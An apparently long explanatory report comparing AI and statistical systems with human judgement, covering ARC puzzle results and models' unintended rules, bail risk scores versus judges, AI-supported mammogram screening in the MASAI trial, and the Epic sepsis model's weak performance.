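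### The rise in ARC scores

Scores on ordinary ARC puzzles have meanwhile risen fast. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results up to early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.0 percent on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 68.8 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The same model passed all five PotARCin tasks on 37.6 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The puzzles and settings differed, but a model can evidently score very high on ARC puzzles and still be much less reliable at using their rules.

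ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments that the solver has to explore. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The foundation reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The second score indicates what Astra can do with software suited to it, so the first is the one to compare with other models.

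Memorised answers or tricks with digits are unlikely to explain such a large rise on interactive tasks. But we cannot tell from the scores which rules a model relied on, and none of the studies of stated rules or potemkins described here included Astra. The failure rates measured on older models may be badly out of date. The gap between getting answers right and using the concept may also persist on harder tasks.

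### Objections to the puzzle tests

A rule that the designers didn't intend can still be valid, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge in the ConceptARC study. Many rules fit any small set of demonstrations, and the designers' choice is only the one that people find natural. In science, a researcher may want a machine to find unfamiliar patterns. How much the difference between rules matters depends on the new cases each rule is applied to. In one puzzle about shapes stacked on top of each other, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This rule worked on all the available test grids but would fail if the bottom shape were densely filled.

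People also take shortcuts, but *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that their errors on such puzzles can often be traced to a plausible idea about the rule. This supports the assumption behind keystones, that people misunderstand concepts in a few recognisable ways. A supervisor can look out for those misunderstandings, but hardly anyone would think to check whether a system was sorting colours by their code numbers.

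The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models. People saw colours, so they had no digits to mislead them, and nobody has tested people on the text version. In a small experiment with GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. The change did not affect the rules behind the puzzles, so this is fairly direct evidence that some of the model's skill depended on the usual digits.

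Similar inconsistencies appear outside these puzzles, which all concern shapes on a grid and so test only one kind of abstraction. Mancoridis and colleagues found them with verbal concepts. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found them in logic by having models write proofs that a program could check step by step. The models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

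But a program can verify the answers to both grids and proofs. A benefits officer deciding whether two people live "as a couple" is using a concept whose boundaries people dispute, and a model's success or failure on the puzzles is weak evidence of how it would apply that concept.

### What remains in dispute

People disagree over whether the failures show that models lack a concept or that they have it but apply it badly, as people who know how to multiply still make mistakes in long sums. The image results support the second explanation, since o3 often stated the right rule and then drew the wrong grid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou likewise found that leading models often plan a proof well and then get the details wrong. If poor execution fully explained the failures, more reasoning should bring a model's rules closer to the intended ones. In the ConceptARC study, more reasoning raised o3's accuracy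 on text without tools from 68.3 to 77.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers that came with the intended rule fell from 72.3 to 68.4 percent. With tools, that share rose from 67.5 to 72.7 percent. Results from one older model cannot settle the question, but extra reasoning did not reliably lead o3 to the intended concept.

Researchers who accept the same results can also disagree about whether understanding has to be humanlike. Qwen's grouping of puzzles by action counts as understanding if any abstraction that works across many cases is enough, but it falls short if the model has to share the designers' concept. The second standard has a practical advantage for delegation, because people can more easily predict and correct a system that divides up the world as they do, though such a system does not necessarily make fewer errors.

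If understanding means applying a concept correctly to new cases, a model can understand some concepts better than others, as Qwen's scores for "centre" and "same and different" illustrate. It is then more useful to test the particular concept a task depends on than to judge whether models understand in general. None of these studies measured how often people fail the potemkin tasks after giving a correct definition, so an important comparison between models and people is still missing.

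## Release before trial: statistical scores compared with judges

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which trained people and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would succeed in a training course or return to prison. The formulas did as well as the people or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and people in 6 to 16 percent.

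When judges decide whether someone should stay in jail until trial, many American courts give them the output of a formula that predicts a return to prison, although the formula has no concept of prison. Researchers have compared the judges' errors with the formulas' errors, and the best studies seem to disagree.

### Why a crude formula can do well

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas tended to predict better than experts even when they counted every fact equally. Statisticians normally use past cases to work out how heavily each fact should count. Dawes just chose the facts and decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

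Suppose a court gives a defendant one point for each of four facts: being under 23, having another charge pending, having recently missed a court date, and having an earlier conviction. Suppose also that the best weights would be 1, 2, 3 and 1.

| Defendant | Facts that apply | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| B | Under 23, pending charge | 2 | 3 |
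| C | Pending charge, missed court date, earlier conviction | 3 | 6 |

Both sets of weights put the three defendants in the same order. They would rank some other defendants differently, but when every fact points towards higher risk, most sensible weightings rank most people similarly. Weights estimated from a small number of past cases also contain errors that equal weights avoid.

The formula also gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, and judges often don't. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The cases were matched only on their recorded facts,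 so the magistrates may have had good reasons for some of the disagreement.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula cannot account for broken legs because they are too rare in the data. But Meehl worried that people would see such exceptions where there were none and override the formula far too often.

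Cases something like the broken leg do occur in Harris County. Manchanda and colleagues looked for short chains of yes-or-no questions that would reproduce each magistrate's rulings. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings fitted none of the chains that performed well. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings. Each was explained by a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county that the data lacked, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but nobody had recorded in the data. The magistrates evidently knew things that a formula would have missed. The study did not follow what the defendants did next, so it does not establish whether the magistrates drew the right conclusions.

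### The bail decision and the score

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant, who has not been convicted of the new charge, can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, require money as security, or order detention. Where the main studies took place, the decision is supposed to depend largely or entirely on what the defendant would do if released.

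The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely known score used in decisions about release before trial. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. It gives separate ratings for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed rule then combines these ratings with other information, such as the county's resources, to produce a recommendation.

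*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's designers appear to have estimated its weights statistically and rounded them to whole numbers. The PSA therefore closely resembles Dawes's formulas, and a clerk could calculate a score by hand. Most risk tools in courts are of this older type. The review also cites a survey of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Given one defendant who got into trouble and one who did not, such a tool assigns the first a higher risk about 64 to 73 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the scores predict modestly better than chance.

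### Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done

Courts learn how defendants behave on release only when a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's choices determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 80, and eight of them are arrested again, a rate of 10 percent. The other 20 might have had a higher rate if released, because the judge may have jailed them for something the data doesn't show, such as a threat against a witness. If so, assuming a 10 percent rate for them makes a formula that would release them look safer than it is.

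Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reduced the problem by using records from New York City, where defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people on average. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people in total as a strict judge would. They already knew the outcomes for everyone still free. They didn't know how the people jailed by even the lenient judges would have behaved if released, so they tried a range of assumptions.

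In these simulations, "crime" mostly means missing a court date. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They tended to release those whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The model left out whatever varied unpredictably from one decision to the next, so that variation did more harm than good.

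Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges where they made such mistakes improved on their decisions. Whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighed the different kinds of error.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

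The judges in the New York study had never seen the algorithm they were compared with. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers judges who see a score and may override it. It uses data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States from 2016 to 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. So these judges did not simply defer to the tool, as people sometimes do in experiments on over-reliance.

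A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The same number of people go free either way, so any difference in results must come from who is released.

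Some of that 80 percent had been in jail, so the researchers had to address the selective labels problem. The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The researchers took everyone below a given score and recorded, for each judge, what share of this group the judge released and what share of those released got into trouble. They plotted one against the other, drew a line across the 62 judges, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how much of the whole group would get into trouble if released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far.

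The researchers measured misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the average. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. The share was still at least 87 percent under a more cautious method, which assumed the best or worst about defendants whom even the most lenient judge had jailed. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, or only new arrests for violence. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues also report that 90 percent did worse and 10 percent better.

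They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. This claim is much less certain. Its margin of error runs from roughly 42 to 97 percent, and it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people in jail would have done so if released. It would be strange if judges were that bad at deciding whom to release, and the effect would disappear if the 14.7 percent estimate were too low by little more than one percentage point.

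The same figures show the effect of releasing more defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have freed 17 more people and led to one or two more cases of misconduct, for a total of about 15.

#### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10 percent of the judges, roughly six people, did better than the algorithm, but the data are too noisy to identify them with confidence. To find out what good judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from all the rest. They call the rest "high-skill", so that group includes more than the 10 percent. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second, which suggests that the differences between judges are not mostly luck.

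The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the score in nearly the same way. The difference between them seems to lie in how they used facts that were not available to the algorithm. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom a court officer had flagged as a threat, although both facts did predict misconduct. They also required money bail more often than the stronger judges, and made less use of supervision and drug or alcohol treatment.

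The weaker and stronger judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, even though the earlier case had no bearing on those defendants. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive. Adding the extra facts to a model of the stronger judges' decisions improved its results by only about a tenth of a point, whereas those judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 points. Most of their advantage is still unexplained, which makes it hard to teach to other judges or build into a better score.

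### The trial in Dane County

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so the study cannot show whether judges would have done better or worse without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. Ben-Michael and Greiner, with several co-authors, report interim results for 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The same judge received the PSA's recommendation in a random half of the cases and decided the other half without it. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person leave without depositing money.

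A false negative here is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that, but the random split lets the researchers measure how the recommendation changes the number of false positives. Suppose that 75 in every 100 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, a number that should be about the same in both halves. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these people without the score and 63 with it, three fewer people get needless cash bail. The researchers can calculate that change from the 60 and the 63 without knowing the 75.

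Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. The decisions did not get measurably better, since neither kind of error changed by a statistically significant amount, overall or for any of the racial and gender groups tested. The judge still disagreed with the score in more than a quarter of cases, usually because the score was harsher.

The PSA score never decided a case on its own, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it could have had, given the data. Even at its best, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. It would not clearly have prevented more new arrests. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to decide. Llama3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail. But Llama3 is an old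 model and had only a few recorded facts to work from, so this result is little evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

How bad this is depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. The judge was clearly preferable to the PSA alone if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive for defendants as a whole. Ben-Michael and Greiner tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better. The paper's summary that the algorithms performed worse is fair about needless bail but too strong if both errors are considered equally bad.

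### How both results can hold

The two studies use different standards for a better decision. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed and compare how well judges and the algorithm pick the right people to release. The Dane County comparison evaluates the PSA's recommendations as given, including its tendency to recommend cash bail. A score can rank people better than a judge and still produce worse decisions because its cut-off is too harsh. The following invented figures are for 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be arrested again.

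| Who decides | Held | Held needlessly | Released and arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Score with its own cut-off | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Score with the judge's release rate | 20 | 10 | 15 |

At the judge's release rate, the score leads to fewer new arrests and fewer needless detentions. At its own cut-off, it makes more errors in total, 35 to the judge's 29, but someone who thinks a new arrest is three times as bad as a needless detention would still prefer it. The results therefore need not conflict. We cannot tell whether the choice of cut-off explains the difference between them, because the published Dane County results do not include a comparison at equal release rates.

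The two studies also test different things. The mid-Atlantic study tested whether judges who already had a score would do better to follow it, and the Dane County study tested whether seeing a score improves a judge's decisions. A score could help judges and still outperform them, or it could outperform them without improving their decisions because they ignore it in the wrong cases.

If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, an experiment with a single judge could easily have happened to include one of those judges. Sixty-two judges give a much better picture of judges in general, but they all worked in one city, where judges generally decide from a written report before the hearing. The city had also developed its score from its own defendants and updated it several times, so the score may have suited local conditions better than the PSA suited Dane County.

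The Dane County trial is the stronger evidence on the effect of showing a judge the PSA, because it randomly assigned which cases got the recommendation. The mid-Atlantic study is stronger on the quality of overrides, but its conclusion depends on extrapolating to defendants whom nobody released. A court considering a score would have to compare it with its own judges, which requires knowing how well they do and at what release rate. It would also have to decide openly how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

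### A recommendation is more than information

A court can give a judge a risk rating with or without a recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright concludes that recommendations affect decisions separately from the prediction, and that this is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can presumably defend the decision more easily if the official tool recommended release.

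In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detention. The rating on the judge's report rose from 5 to 6 at the same point, so the drop could reflect the advice, the higher number or both. Albright's finding suggests that the advice accounts for some of the drop.

Whoever sets the cut-off therefore changes what happens to borderline defendants, even if judges learn nothing new about them. This can help a court that wants to jail fewer people, but a harsh cut-off can also put people in jail, even though a judge still signs every decision.

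### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

All these studies judge success partly or wholly by arrests, which are a proxy for crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are mistaken. Suppose that 20 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime while on release, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates will be 10 and 5 percent. A score trained on those arrest records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and it will appear accurate when tested against the same records.

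Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. The New York results rest mainly on missed court dates, and the mid-Atlantic judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only those. So biased arrest records probably do not explain why the formulas beat most judges in those two cities, but they remain a problem for any score that courts use to predict new crimes.

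Even with perfect records, a score cannot satisfy every idea of fairness if groups differ in their rates of rearrest. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 40 and 20 would be arrested again. The score flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and half of the flags are right in each, so a flag means the same for both groups. But the score wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people in the first group who would not be arrested again, or 33 percent, and 10 of the 80 in the second, or 12.5 percent. The same limit applies to judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of them produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer.

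### Liberty and prediction

Neither an algorithm nor arrest records can determine how much risk justifies jailing someone. In the mid-Atlantic city, the figures for people released against the algorithm's advice imply that about 29 percent of them missed court or were arrested again, so roughly seven in ten did neither. The people judges kept in jail may have been riskier. But if the 29 percent rate holds for everyone the algorithm advised jailing, then by the same threshold rule used for medical decisions, jailing them all makes sense only if preventing one case of misconduct is worth jailing at least 2.4 people who would have caused no trouble.

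Some people would object that the state should not jail an unconvicted person because of what similar people have done, however accurate the forecast. That objection applies to judges who jail people on their own forecasts as well as to statistical scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the objection there is to the law as much as to the algorithm.

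A better argument for keeping a person in charge is that someone must be able to correct the record. Manchanda and colleagues argue that people will always be needed when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual, and the errors they found in the Harris County records support this. But a defendant can point out a mistake only if someone listens before deciding. In the mid-Atlantic city, the defendant appeared by video from the jail, the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge had usually decided before it began.

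## Two hospital systems: reading mammograms and predicting sepsis

Outcomes are easier to observe in breast screening than in bail decisions, because a programme can follow the women it sends home and count the cancers that appear later. Swedish researchers did this with more than 100,000 women to test software that scores mammograms (breast X-rays).

American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model after far less testing than the mammogram software had undergone. The model searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both systems rely on statistical patterns in past cases, which they can find without a concept of disease. The mammogram software did well in its trial, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the sepsis model when it did poorly in an independent test.

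### The MASAI trial, step by step

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each scan, since the second may see a tumour that the first overlooked, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

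1. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists. It assigned 105,934 women in this way between April 2021 and December 2022.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The program's settings were meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
3. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the event, 7.2 percent of scans scored 10.
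4. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but their instructions were to read the images before turning on the marks.
5. The radiologists cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or took the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The software therefore determined how many people looked at a scan and highlighted parts of it for them, but it never cleared or recalled anyone. Radiologists also often overruled it. They had instructions to recall women it ranked in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women.

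| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with a margin of error from 9 to 51 percent, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The number of false positives was almost the same. The workload reduction is measured in readings, not hours, so it would overstate the time saved if radiologists spent longer on each scan when using the software.

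Radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings, perhaps because the scores and marks helped them. Hernström and colleagues showed them the scores because they expected radiologists to search harder on scans scored as high-risk and raise fewer false alarms on those scored as low-risk. The marks may also have kept radiologists from overlooking small tumours. The trial doesn't show how much each helped, because the same radiologists saw both.

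Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and treating them does only harm. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which are the cancers screening is supposed to catch. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue, and none of this increase was in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

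### Cancers found between screenings

A better test of screening is how many cancers it misses. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than the ones found at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group.

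That is 12 percent fewer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The trial ruled that out, so it showed non-inferiority, but it did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, though the trial did not establish that the software caused the difference.

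The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

However, the higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed a year or two earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these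 explanations. According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's three analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. The largest study elsewhere covered 463,094 women in Germany and found that cancer detection was 18 percent higher with AI support. But the German radiologists chose whether to use the software, and those who used it may have differed from those who did not, so the Swedish trial, though smaller, is much better evidence that AI support increases detection.

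### Reading without a radiologist

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial provides no direct evidence about software that works alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of such software, covering 1.2 million examinations. On average, the software scored a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it 89 percent of the time. But the results varied so much between studies that the researchers would expect a figure anywhere from 73 to 96 percent in a new screening programme.

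Only three of the studies measured radiologists in the same way. The software scored higher than the radiologists in two of them (84 versus 81 percent, and 80 versus 74 percent) and lower in the third (83 versus 93 percent).

A programme also needs a cut-off for recalling women. In the nine studies that reported results at a particular cut-off, the software's pooled sensitivity was 73.3 percent and its specificity was 92.4 percent. At that specificity, a programme would flag about 76 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with about 15 recalled needlessly in MASAI. The comparison is rough because the studies used different cut-offs and came from different countries, but it helps explain why Ciurescu and colleagues support using AI as a second reader or to sort scans, not to replace radiologists.

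They also found no sign that results had improved between 2019 and 2025. Each study tested the software on different women, though, so the software may still have improved. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans. Among the cancers that radiologists had found, the version used in MASAI gave 87.1 percent a score of 10, and the newer version gave 93.5 percent that score. Both versions gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers.

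#### Leaving out the low-risk scans

Software could also clear the scans it rates least likely to show cancer and leave the rest to radiologists. More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

About 68 percent of the Norwegian scans scored 1 to 7, and 99.9 percent of those women had no cancer found at screening or in the following two years. That is only slightly higher than the 99.2 percent for all the scans. With the older version, the programme would have missed 32 of the 737 cancers found at screening if no radiologist had read the low-scoring scans. With the newer one, it would have missed 10. But many of the interval cancers that radiologists had missed scored 10, so a programme could find some extra cancers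 by acting on the high scores while missing others by ignoring the low ones.

A trial of 31,301 women tested this arrangement. According to its abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the software classed low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women.

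OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy and the usual reading found 252 cancers between them. The AI strategy missed 24 of these and the usual reading missed 54. The software had classed 11 of the 24 as low-risk. The usual reading caught those 11, but in a clinic that relied on the software, no radiologist would have seen the scans and the women would have received a normal result. A programme that adopts the AI strategy would miss some cancers that the usual reading catches, but it would find more overall.

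In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93 to 104 percent. Radiologists read the same women's scans, so nobody depended on the software alone. This is good evidence that one system could match double reading in one Swedish programme, but results elsewhere vary too widely to assume it would do so in another. The evidence for letting software clear the lowest-risk scans is stronger, though it also depends on where a programme sets the risk threshold.

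How much work the software saves also depends on where it is used in the screening process. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that sorting scans by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with software may simply move the work to the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

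In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients can deteriorate within hours, so doctors try to give antibiotics early. The first signs, such as a fever or a fast heartbeat, are also common in other conditions.

Many hospitals keep their medical records in software from Epic, an American company. Epic's sepsis model repeatedly calculates a risk score from a patient's record, including vital signs and test results, and hospitals can set it to send an alert when the score passes a chosen level. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals deployed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

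In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an evaluation, based on 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 percent of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

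Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how poorly the model did overall. A doctor who receives a false alarm cannot tell whether it is one of a few or one of thousands. She is even less likely to learn about a patient with sepsis whom the model missed, unless somebody goes back and checks.

### Why accurate alerts can be mostly wrong

An alert can be accurate for sick and healthy patients alike and still be wrong most of the time, if the condition is rare. Let q be the share of patients who have the condition, s the alert's sensitivity and r its specificity. The share of alerts that are correct is then

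q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − r))

The Michigan figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The table compares the Epic model with a hypothetical alert that correctly classifies 90 percent of patients with sepsis and 90 percent of those without it.

| For every 1,000 patients | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
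| Epic model, 66 with sepsis | 22 | 44 | 159 | 12% |
| Imaginary alert, 66 with sepsis | 59 | 7 | 93 | 39% |
| Imaginary alert, 10 with sepsis | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

In the last row, ten patients have sepsis, and the alert catches nine of them. It also goes off for a tenth of the 990 patients without sepsis, which makes 99 false alarms. So only nine of the 108 patients who trigger an alert have sepsis, although the alert correctly classifies 90 percent of the patients with sepsis and 90 percent of those without it.

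The rarity of sepsis therefore explains only part of the Epic model's poor performance. At the same rate of sepsis, most of the imaginary system's alerts would still be wrong, but it would catch far more cases and raise fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because a system that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93 percent of patients, compared with roughly 80 percent for the Epic model.

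Whether one correct alert in eight is good enough depends on what the alert leads to. By the threshold rule, checking all eight patients is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one case of sepsis outweighs the harm of about seven needless checks. That may well be true if the check is a quick look at the bedside. Giving all eight patients strong antibiotics is much harder to justify, as is interrupting a nurse who has already had a dozen false alarms that day.

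### Predicting what doctors already suspect

The 2021 evaluation did not establish how much of the model's modest success was useful. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, including blood cultures to look for bacteria, and may start antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses to calculate its score. If the score then rises, the alert may arrive before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis and count as an early warning, even though the doctor has already begun to act.

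In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, checked for this by leaving out predictions made after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. The model's accuracy fell to about the level of chance, which suggests that its predictions had been based partly on the doctors' behaviour instead of the patient's condition. Using the doctors' orders in this way would raise the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test.

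The shortcut could still be useful for alerting a second doctor to something a colleague has noticed. But it can't give the first doctor the early warning that hospitals wanted from the model. It could also work less well if staff came to rely on it, because doctors who waited for an alert before ordering tests would remove the clues that produce the alert.

Both Michigan teams tested the model's first version. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it, so the earlier results don't show how well the new version works. Training on local records fits the model better to a hospital's patients, but also to its doctors' habits. A fair evaluation therefore still has to separate predictions made before doctors first suspected sepsis from those made after.

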